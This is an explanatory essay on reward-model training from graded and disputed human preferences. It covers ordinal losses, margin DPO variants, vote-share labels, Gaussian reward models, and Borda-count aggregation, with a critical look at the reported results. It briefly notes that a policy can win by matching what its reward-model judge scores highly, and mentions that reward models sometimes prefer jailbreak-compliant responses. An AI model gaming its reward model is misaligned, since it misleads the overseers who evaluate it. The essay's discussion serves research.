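Afsharrad and colleagues tested the plain loss in only one setting, Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The plain model made 433 errors on RewardBench and the ordinal model made 282, or 35 percent fewer. The benchmark has 2,985 pairs, so 282 errors is an accuracy of 90.6 percent. The same combination scored lower than that in three of the four RewardBench categories (72.8, 80.4 and 89.7), so the error count probably comes from a different checkpoint or selection of pairs.

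The paper puts even more weight on the size of the errors. When the plain model preferred the wrong response, it scored that response 3.83 points higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. But the two models' scores are on different scales. The penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordinal model's scores small, while the plain loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen. A fair comparison would divide each error by the typical gap between responses that the same model orders correctly.

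Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their ordinal method predicts the strength of a preference to within one step about 85 percent of the time on the HelpSteer3 validation set. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it came within one step 72.5 percent of the time and was exactly right 29.7 percent of the time. This is clearly better than always answering "equal", which would come within one step on about 55 percent of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole, the share rated −1, 0 or +1. The other three losses, with thresholds fitted after training, came within one step only 37 to 49 percent of the time, which suggests that those thresholds fitted new data badly.

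The 85 percent is less impressive than it looks, because most HelpSteer3 ratings cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. A model that predicted only the direction could output "better" every time and be within one step of "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Exact-match accuracy is more informative, and the ordinal model's was about 55 percent on HelpSteer3.

### When graded labels provably help

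Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, studied soft labels from a theoretical angle. They turn each answer into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "same", and train with the soft-label loss. Their results depend on one condition:

E[Z | prompt and both responses] = P(the first response is better)

The condition requires the raters' numbers to average out to the share of the whole population that prefers the first response, although any one rater may be far off. An ordinary two-way choice satisfies it if raters are a random sample of the population. If a graded scale also satisfies it, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model with unlimited data. With limited data, graded labels have an advantage because they are less noisy.

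Suppose 80 percent of people prefer the first response. Two-way labels are 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 0.16. On a scale with a tie, labels that are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 have the same average but a variance of only 0.06. Liu, Pan and colleagues proved that graded labels whose average matches the share of people who prefer the first response never give a higher Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise, than two-way labels. The guaranteed limit on how far performance can drop on new data is therefore at least as tight, though any particular reward model may not be more accurate.

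Real raters could easily break the condition. Suppose 70 percent of people slightly prefer A and the other 30 percent slightly prefer B. The average label is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6, so the reward model learns to predict that 60 percent prefer A. The split between raters already reflects the uncertainty, so softening each label counts it twice. The condition can also fail when raters agree, since nearly everyone may prefer an answer without a typo yet call it only slightly better.

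Both examples arise because raters report how much better a response is, while the loss requires the share of people who would prefer it. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling raters in the instructions that "slightly better" means 75 percent of the population would prefer that response. This gives the numbers a clear meaning, but raters must then predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own, and some may be bad at it.

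In their experiments, the condition held by design. An existing reward model supplied the true probabilities, and the researchers drew labels from them at different levels of detail. They trained two small models five times for each kind of label and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
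| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Adding a middle option produces most of the gain, and going from three levels to five adds little. All the versions scored between 93 and 94 percent on data like the training set. The experiment confirms that graded labels can help when they mean what the theory requires, but it cannot show whether labels from people meet that requirement.

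### Strength in direct policy training

All of these losses carry over to DPO, since it also trains on the difference between two scores. If A is the difference between the two responses' log-probability ratios and β is DPO's constant, a margin gives

L = −log σ(β·A − τ·m_k)

where τ sets the size of the margins. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced this idea in 2024 as DPO with an offset, or ODPO. The policy now has to raise the relative probability of a much better response further than that of a slightly better one.

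Wang and colleagues tried plain, margin and scaled DPO on their data. AlpacaEval scores were 40.4, 41.1 and 41.0, with standard errors of about 1.7. Arena Hard scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of almost three points. They conclude that the scaled version performs best, but the differences are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. Reinforcement learning with their best reward model reached 57.6 on AlpacaEval and 85.0 on Arena Hard, so the choice of training method mattered far more than the choice of DPO loss.

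The margin may have made so little difference because the researchers set β to 0.001 for margin DPO. With that β, the winner's log-probability ratio would have to exceed the loser's by 3,000 to meet a margin of 3, which is hardly possible for responses of about 1,500 characters. No pair could come close to its margin, so the margins only gave strong preferences a little more weight in the gradient. At the start of training, a "much better" pair had 1.3 times the weight of a "slightly better" one.

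*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, from September 2026, adds a scale q for each prompt. It starts from a Bradley–Terry model in which some prompts produce noisier judgements than others, so that the same gap in quality leads to a more even vote. The researchers test two places for the scale:

Scale the gap only: −log σ( β·A/q − τ·m_k )

Scale gap and margin: −log σ( (β·A − τ·m_k)/q )

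With a margin of 3 and q = 2, the first version raises the gap a pair needs from 3 to 6. The second keeps the required gap at 3 but makes the loss less sensitive to how far the pair's actual gap is from 3.

A single comparison cannot determine q, because a larger gap with a larger scale fits it equally well. Several comparisons of responses to the same prompt can, but only if their margins don't fit on one line. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for the three responses reproduce all of them, so q stays undetermined. If the margin for A over C is 3, no such values exist and the comparisons fix q. Most prompts in the training data have only one pair, so the researchers estimate the scale from features of the prompt instead:

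1. Split the training prompts into five groups, and train five auxiliary policies with fixed margins, each on four of the groups.
2. Calculate the gap for every pair with the policy that did not train on its prompt.
3. Train a small network to predict q from the prompt, with values between 0.5 and 2 and a geometric mean of 1.
4. Freeze that network and train the final policy.

In step 3, a pair whose gap falls short of its margin pushes q up, and a pair that exceeds its margin pushes q down. The final policy therefore becomes less sensitive to prompts on which the auxiliary policies fell short. Those prompts may divide raters, or they may simply be hard to learn. The researchers acknowledge that q does not necessarily measure noise in the ratings. They also proved that differences in response length alone can produce different scales, so their strongest version divides each log-probability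 ratio by the number of tokens in the response.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 and compared each method's responses with those of ordinary DPO. The table gives win rates on two sets of prompts, with ties counted as half a win. The versions with a learned scale apply it to both the gap and the margin.

| Method | 400 prompts | 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ODPO | 55.50% | 52.81% |
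| Fixed margins | 58.13% | 54.75% |
| Margins and learned scale | 59.38% | 55.81% |
| Margins and length correction | 62.00% | 56.56% |
| Margins, learned scale and length correction | 68.00% | 65.31% |

The researchers selected the strongest version by testing on the 400 prompts, so the 65.31 percent from the other 800 is the fairer estimate. Margins alone add little. The learned scale adds about one point without the length correction and almost nine with it. Each row comes from a single training run, so the reported interval of 62.0 to 68.6 percent for the best result doesn't include variation between runs. The method requires five extra policies and therefore uses much more computation than the DPO run it beats.

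The judge of these responses was a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, not a human, and a policy can win by matching what that model scores highly. In a second test, GPT-4.1 compared each method's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's. After an adjustment for length, the full method won 21.62 percent of those comparisons, against 17.83 percent without the learned scale and 16.39 percent for DPO. Both judges thus favoured the full method, but they disagreed about SimPO, another variant of DPO that corrects for length. SimPO's responses beat DPO's in 58.94 percent of the 800 comparisons judged by the reward model, but under GPT-4.1 SimPO did slightly worse than DPO, at 15.30 percent against 16.39.

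## Training signals that keep disagreement

Most losses that use preference strength take one rating per pair. If several raters judged the pair, a developer can also train on how their votes split. The split is easy to record in a label, but building a reward model that predicts it for new pairs is much harder.

### Vote shares as labels

Suppose m raters judge a pair and a share p of them prefer response A. With d as A's score minus B's, each vote for A has a loss of −log σ(d) and each vote for B has a loss of −log σ(−d). There are p·m votes for A and (1 − p)·m for B, so the average loss per vote is

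(1/m) × [ −p·m·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·m·log σ(−d) ] = −p·log σ(d) − (1 − p)·log σ(−d)

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry loss with the vote share as a soft label. The two sides are equal for every d, so they have the same slope, σ(d) − p, and the same optimum, d = ln(p/(1 − p)). A three-to-one vote gives a gap of ln 3 whether the developer enters four rows or one row labelled 0.75.

The two versions can still weight pairs differently. With separate rows, a pair with five raters has five thirds the weight of a pair with three. In a dataset like HelpSteer2, where contested samples got extra raters, separate rows therefore put more weight on contested pairs.

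Vote shares from small panels are rough. If 85 percent of people prefer A, four raters will all choose A about 52 percent of the time. The label is then 1, which again has no finite best gap. One remedy is to add an imaginary vote for each side. A four-to-none vote then gives a label of 5/6, and the best gap is ln 5, or about 1.61.

Fang and colleagues trained two Bradley–Terry reward models with 3 billion parameters on MultiPref, one with vote shares and one with majority labels. The vote-share model did worse on RewardBench (71.7 percent of pairs correct, against 75.9) and better on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3 against 57.1). It also had a better Brier score on PPE-P (0.236 against 0.295). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The majority-label model was so overconfident that it scored worse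 than the 0.25 a model would get by always predicting 50 percent.

Most RewardBench pairs have one clearly correct response, which may be why confident labels did well there. With HelpSteer3 data, vote shares scored higher on both benchmarks (79.4 against 77.7, and 60.9 against 60.3). But Nvidia's filter left few split votes in its public ratings, so MultiPref is the better test.

### What a small gap can hide

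Suppose 100 people compare two nearly identical greetings and pick at random. Another 100 compare a blunt reply with a gentle one, and half strongly prefer the blunt reply while half strongly prefer the gentle one. Both votes split about 50–50, so the vote-share loss gives the two responses in each pair nearly the same score. It doesn't matter which greeting the policy uses, but either reply will annoy half of the users, so it might be worth asking them which style they want.

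Strength labels would distinguish the two cases, since most raters would choose "slightly better" for the greetings and "much better" for the replies. Averaging those labels removes the distinction, because both averages are close to zero.

Even an accurate vote share can have little effect on the final policy. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the starting model. If A and B start out equally likely, the optimal policy gives A with odds of e^(d/β) to 1, where d is A's reward minus B's. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer A, so that e^d is 1.5. The policy gives A 60 percent of the time with β = 1, but 98 percent of the time with β = 0.1, because the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls this amplification of majority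 views "preference collapse".

### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models distinguish response pairs on which raters disagreed from those on which they agreed. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either majority labels or every rater's vote, then evaluated the resulting models on 500 held-out pairs each from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Both kinds of model favoured one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

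One of the models was trained to predict combined helpfulness scores on HelpSteer2's five-point scale. Its predictions for the two responses in a pair differed by an average of 1.57 points when no rater had rejected the majority's choice, 1.22 when raters were divided, and 1.34 when raters had significantly preferred opposite responses. The average gap was 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie, so the predictions were much better for identifying similar responses than controversial ones.

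Training on all votes reduced the model's confidence on every kind of pair. On MultiPref, the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent on agreed pairs and from 66 to 58 percent on agreed ties. The loss has the right optimum for every training pair, so the difficulty is probably in generalising to new ones. If the network can't predict from the text which new pairs will divide people, it will be less confident on all of them.

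### Scores with a spread

Zhang and colleagues then had the reward model predict a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response instead of a single score. A rater's impression of the gap between A and B follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2·ρ·s_A·s_B

This is Thurstone's law with a separate spread for every response. The researchers set the correlation ρ to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant, and used it only in training. Impressions between −0.5 and 0.5 count as ties, those up to 1.5 in either direction as slight preferences, and larger ones as significant preferences. Training brings the predicted share of each answer close to the share of raters who gave it.

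For two responses with equal means and no correlation, the model predicts these answers:

| Standard deviation of each response | Tie | Slight preference for either | Significant preference for either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 19% | 33% | 48% |

Both rows give an even vote, but the model can now represent indifference and strong division differently.

The researchers tested this in practice using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. For ordinary reward models, they took a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of division. For the new model, they used a small value of |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(s_A + s_B), with λ tuned on separate data.

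The comparison included an older method from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which also predicts means and variances but learns only from which response each rater preferred. Another model, used only for HelpSteer2, predicted how raters' scores for a response would be distributed across the five-point scale. A response counted as divisive if both a 1 and a 5 were likely.

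| Reward model | MultiPref: accuracy | MultiPref: AUROC | HelpSteer2: accuracy | HelpSteer2: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, direction only | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, all answers | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution over five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

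The best distributional model on each dataset beats the majority-label model by about 0.16, the gain that Zhang and colleagues report. Accuracy hardly changes.

Part of that gain comes from a baseline that is worse than guessing. An AUROC below 0.5 means that pairs raters disagreed on tended to have larger score gaps than pairs they agreed on. On MultiPref, Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model scored 0.400, so a detector that took its large gaps as a sign of disagreement would have scored 0.600, nearly as much as the new model. Perhaps responses that differ a lot, for instance in length, produce both large gaps and divided opinions. The new model beats guessing by 0.115 on MultiPref and 0.148 on HelpSteer2. It could help decide which pairs should go to more raters, but it is too weak to replace them.

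The researchers also used the five-score model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Among the 50 prompts it ranked as most divisive, 21 had one response that complied and one that refused, and 8 were ambiguous. The judge preferred the complying response in all 21 cases. A developer could remove such prompts or examine them separately. Without a count of such prompts among 50 random ones, it is unclear whether the search did much better than chance.

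### Fixing the mean and the variance

Models that give each response a normal distribution of scores are also called Gaussian reward models. If the two draws are independent, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, this is 76 percent. Means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10 also give 76 percent, so comparisons leave the common unit of means and spreads undetermined, as well as the zero point. The fixed boundaries at 0.5 and 1.5 in Zhang and colleagues' model do supply a unit, but not a zero point.

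In May 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed adding two yes-or-no labels for single responses: whether the quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁, and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of the two yes answers, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve. Then r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂, and subtracting one equation from the other gives

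s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. One response has an 84 percent chance of exceeding the low threshold (z₁ = 1) and a 50 percent chance of exceeding the high one (z₂ = 0), so its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 2. Another response also has a 50 percent chance of exceeding the high threshold, but a 97.7 percent chance of exceeding the low one (z₁ = 2), so its mean is also 1 but its standard deviation is only 1. In practice, each response has just one label per threshold, so the network has to learn these probabilities from many similar responses.

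The table shows the percentage of pairs that 3-billion-parameter reward models judged correctly. All three used vote shares, and the threshold labels in the last row came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7 | 59.3 | 79.4 | 60.9 |
| Gaussian | 73.2 | 57.7 | 78.7 | 60.3 |
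| Gaussian with thresholds | 80.4 | 58.2 | 83.8 | 61.4 |

Learning a variance without the thresholds made little difference, as the theory would suggest. The predicted means and spreads were strongly correlated. The thresholds improved RewardBench accuracy by 4 to 9 points over Bradley–Terry. On PPE-P the effect was much smaller, and after training on MultiPref the plain Bradley–Terry model was better.

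It isn't clear that the improvement comes from fixing the mean and variance, because some of it may be knowledge passed on from the strong AI models that produced the threshold labels. These were either language models acting as judges or an existing reward model, and the baselines had no access to their labels. A Bradley–Terry model that also learns from these labels would be a fairer baseline.

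The labels also contain no disagreement, because the researchers gave each response a single quality score and checked whether that score exceeded the two thresholds. The spread that the model learns from these labels therefore reflects how hard the label is to predict, not how much people differ. Labels from several human raters would fit the theory better.

Fang and colleagues tested the learned spread in best-of-N selection, where a reward model picks the best of several responses. They ranked responses by a low quantile of the distribution instead of the mean. At the 10 percent quantile, the score is r − 1.28·s, so the two responses in the example score −1.56 and −0.28 despite their equal means. Lower quantiles selected responses that scored higher on a larger reward model. This rule helps if a large spread reflects the model's uncertainty, but if it reflects differences in people's tastes,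 the rule favours bland responses over ones that some people love.

### Ranking pairs by agreement

*ResponseRank* (December 2025) uses agreement to order pairs instead of setting a target for each gap. It takes a small group of pairs, ranks them from the strongest preference to the weakest, and trains the score gaps to follow that order. With d₁ as the gap for the strongest preference and d_k for the weakest, the loss is

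L = −Σ_j log( e^(d_j) / (e^(d_j) + … + e^(d_k) + 1) )

The 1 represents an imaginary pair with a gap of zero that always ranks last, so the loss also rewards positive gaps, where the preferred response scores higher. For a group of one pair, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

If the gap is 2 for a pair with strong agreement and 1 for a pair with weak agreement, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53. The Bradley–Terry loss for the two pairs totals 0.44 in both cases, because it doesn't compare one pair's gap with another's.

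To measure agreement on MultiPref, the researchers gave each clear preference a weight of 1 and each slight preference a weight of 0.5, subtracted the total for one response from the total for the other, and divided by four. They took the direction of the preference from one randomly chosen rater and used different training and test sets in each of 30 runs. RewardBench 2 is a harder successor to RewardBench.

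| Pairs ranked by | Average score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 |
| Agreement between raters | 55.6 |

Agreement added 3.0 points, while stated strength added 0.6, which was not statistically significant. With 30 runs per method, the gain from agreement is more convincing than most differences between loss functions.

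Response time did no better than a random order. Quick answers often indicate strong preferences in psychology experiments, but the time recorded for MultiPref's raters also included rating several qualities and writing justifications. Within each rater's answers, response time typically had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts and only −0.08 with agreement. Among pairs of similar length, the correlation with agreement was even weaker, at −0.05.

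The agreement method reached Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs, but it needs four judgements per pair to measure agreement, so it uses nearly three times as many judgements in total. Measuring agreement on only a small sample of pairs wouldn't be enough, because the method's advantage on RewardBench 2 disappeared when about three quarters of the agreement data were missing. The method therefore best suits datasets that already have several raters per pair.

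The researchers also tried the agreement data as soft labels in the Bradley–Terry loss. One version gained 0.5 points on RewardBench 2 and another lost 0.4, and neither change was statistically significant. Soft labels need to be accurate probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than ranking the pairs in the right order. The labels also differed from vote shares. If four raters all slightly prefer A, the agreement score is 0.5 and the label is 0.75, although A's vote share is 100%.

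The version that gained 0.5 points also applied the label to the randomly chosen rater's favourite. If three raters clearly prefer A and one clearly prefers B, the label is 0.75 for A three quarters of the time and 0.75 for B otherwise. The average label for A is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which counts the disagreement twice. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against plain vote shares.

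*ResponseRank* doesn't distinguish indifferent raters from divided ones either. A two-to-two split has an agreement score of zero whether the four preferences are slight or clear, so the method ranks the pair at the bottom in either case. If the randomly chosen rater called a tie, the method drops the pair.

### Selecting pairs by agreement

A developer can also use agreement to choose which pairs to train on. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on summaries of forum posts. They built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from a public OpenAI dataset: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a mix that matched the full dataset, and a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each.

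The mix gave the highest accuracy on test pairs, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst. This is unsurprising, because the winner is arbitrary when 22 raters split 11 to 11. The researchers argue that a model trained on the highest-agreement set learns only superficial differences, since raters agree most when one summary is obviously bad.

They also checked how well each reward model's scores matched experts' ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation:

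| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The random sample and the mix had nearly the same spread of agreement, yet they differ by 0.34 on consistency with the source. Differences of that size evidently arise for reasons other than agreement, so the table doesn't show that the mix is better than the highest-agreement set. It does give a reason to avoid training only on contested pairs with hard labels. The study doesn't show whether those pairs would have been useful with vote shares as labels.

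Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating the easy comparisons automatically and saving human raters for the close ones. AI models can also supply the votes. PersonalLLM, one of Fang and colleagues' datasets, uses existing reward models to simulate people with different tastes. Training on the simulated vote shares instead of majority labels barely changed accuracy on PPE-P (59.2 against 59.5 percent), but the average logarithmic loss fell from 1.251 to 0.729, still worse than the 0.693 from always answering 50 percent. Simulated disagreement removed most of the overconfidence but didn't produce useful probabilities for real people's choices, perhaps because the simulated votes were split on different comparisons than people's votes are.

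### Pooled votes as a Borda count

A reward model trained on different people's votes has to combine them into one order, even if the labels keep every vote share. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank the responses in a set by Borda count, which they define as a response's average probability of winning against all the responses in the set, including itself, which counts as one half. This holds if the developer compares random pairs from the set, has unlimited data, and fits a separate score to each response with a small penalty on large scores.

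Their motivating example is a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are from high-income families and don't need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose the chatbot has three possible responses: A describes campus visits, B explains the grant well, and C explains it badly. High-income applicants, 60 percent of the total, rank them A, B, C. The others rank them B, C, A.

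| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 60% | 56.7% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 100% | 63.3% |
| C | 40% | 0% | 50% | 30.0% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although 60 percent of applicants prefer A to both of the others. It scores B 0.31 above A and predicts that 58 percent prefer B to A, when only 40 percent do. Without C, A would win 60 to 40, so adding a response that nobody ranks first reverses the order of the other two.

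The rule ignores how much the grant matters to low-income applicants, though the result here may look fair to them. If A and B are the only options, A wins even if 60 percent barely care and 40 percent can't afford college without the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast this with a model fitted to numerical utilities by least squares, which learns the average utility and so gives strong needs more weight. That approach requires scores that mean the same thing for every person, and real pointwise ratings often don't meet that requirement.

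The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the high-income group claims to prefer the bad grant explanation to the good one, B's Borda count falls to 43.3 percent and A wins. Paid raters seldom have a stake in the outcome, but users who rate a product they rely on might.

Real reward-model data do not meet the theorem's assumptions, because most prompts have only two responses and what the network learns from one prompt affects its scores for others. For one isolated pair, the Borda order is the majority's choice. The theorem is still a useful warning that the order can depend on which responses the developer chose to compare.

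Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for the missing information about raters, including the instructions they followed. Anthropic's public dataset combines comparisons based on helpfulness with others based on harmlessness, so a single score has to reflect both. When the researchers predicted a distribution of scores instead, they could use its spread to identify responses on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising that spread greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred responses that complied with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

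### Sets of reward models

Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a weighted set of models, each with its own consistent ranking of responses. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the models that rank one response higher equals the share of people who prefer that response. The calibration error is the average squared difference between this weight and this share.

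In the college example, two reward models together reproduce the vote shares exactly. One has the order A, B, C and a weight of 0.6, and the other has the order B, C, A and a weight of 0.4. The best single order is A, B, C, with an error of (0.4² + 0.4² + 0²)/3, or 0.107.

The method works without data on who cast each vote, but without that data it can't recover the real groups. Suppose every pair among three responses splits 50–50. Half of the people may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, or all six possible orders may be equally common. Both populations produce the same splits, so a calibrated set describes one population that could have produced them.

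Finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard, even with one prompt and exact vote shares, but an approximate set can be fairly small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error would be at most 1/(4k), the largest variance that a vote share from k people can have. With 25 people, this limit is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Halpern and colleagues proved that a set whose size is proportional to 1/ε can always achieve a squared error of ε.

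The method builds such sets by adding one reward model at a time, training it on the remaining errors and then adjusting its weight in the set. The resulting sets had lower calibration errors than the best possible single order, but this is a modest standard because a single order can only predict 0 or 100 percent for each pair. A Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares can predict anything in between, so it is a harder baseline to beat at predicting those shares, though it still can't supply several coherent points of view.

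Errors in the votes also limit how well anyone can measure calibration. When opinion is evenly divided, the observed share among four raters has a variance of 0.0625, so even a perfect set would show an average squared error of that size. Every set's error rises by the same amount, so comparisons between sets remain valid, but each set looks worse than it is.

A calibrated set could contain members with extreme views. Halpern and colleagues proved that a developer can remove such outliers with a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is weak for realistic numbers. With an error of 0.01 and one possible setting of the theorem, a member counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement with people exceeds 60 percent plus five times the lowest achievable rate. If the best reward model disagrees with people 10 percent of the time, the threshold is 110 percent, so no member can count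 as an outlier.

Each member of the set trains its own policy, and Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use these policies. The system can show users a range of answers or merge them into one, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preferences, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. All of these cost more than running one model. The researchers prefer small sets partly because of this cost and partly because a separate model for every user could create echo chambers.

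### The case for one majority answer

Many products need one consistent policy. A company can't sensibly have its chatbot choose at random whether to answer a dangerous question, even if raters are evenly split. It may also choose a rule other than the majority's. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who have a model refuse whenever any user thinks it should, or ask for clarification when a prompt is ambiguous.

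Some dissent is error, and a method that preserves every vote preserves the errors too. Suppose a false proof fools 20 percent of raters. A perfectly calibrated set of reward models gives 20 percent of its weight to models that prefer the false proof, and a system that picks policies at random would favour that proof for one user in five. For questions with a correct answer, it is clearly better to follow the majority, or better yet an expert. Majority labels also did better than vote shares on RewardBench when Fang and colleagues trained on MultiPref.

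A developer who wants one answer can still train on vote shares and then choose the response with the higher score, because for any single pair the majority's choice has the higher score at the optimum. The developer can then decide how to handle disagreement after training, and can treat disagreement about a proof differently from disagreement about tone.

Some disagreements also disappear when the model knows more about the user. In the college example, the members of each group agree completely with one another about the best response. If the prompt mentions the applicant's family income, a single policy can describe campus visits to one applicant and explain the grant to another.
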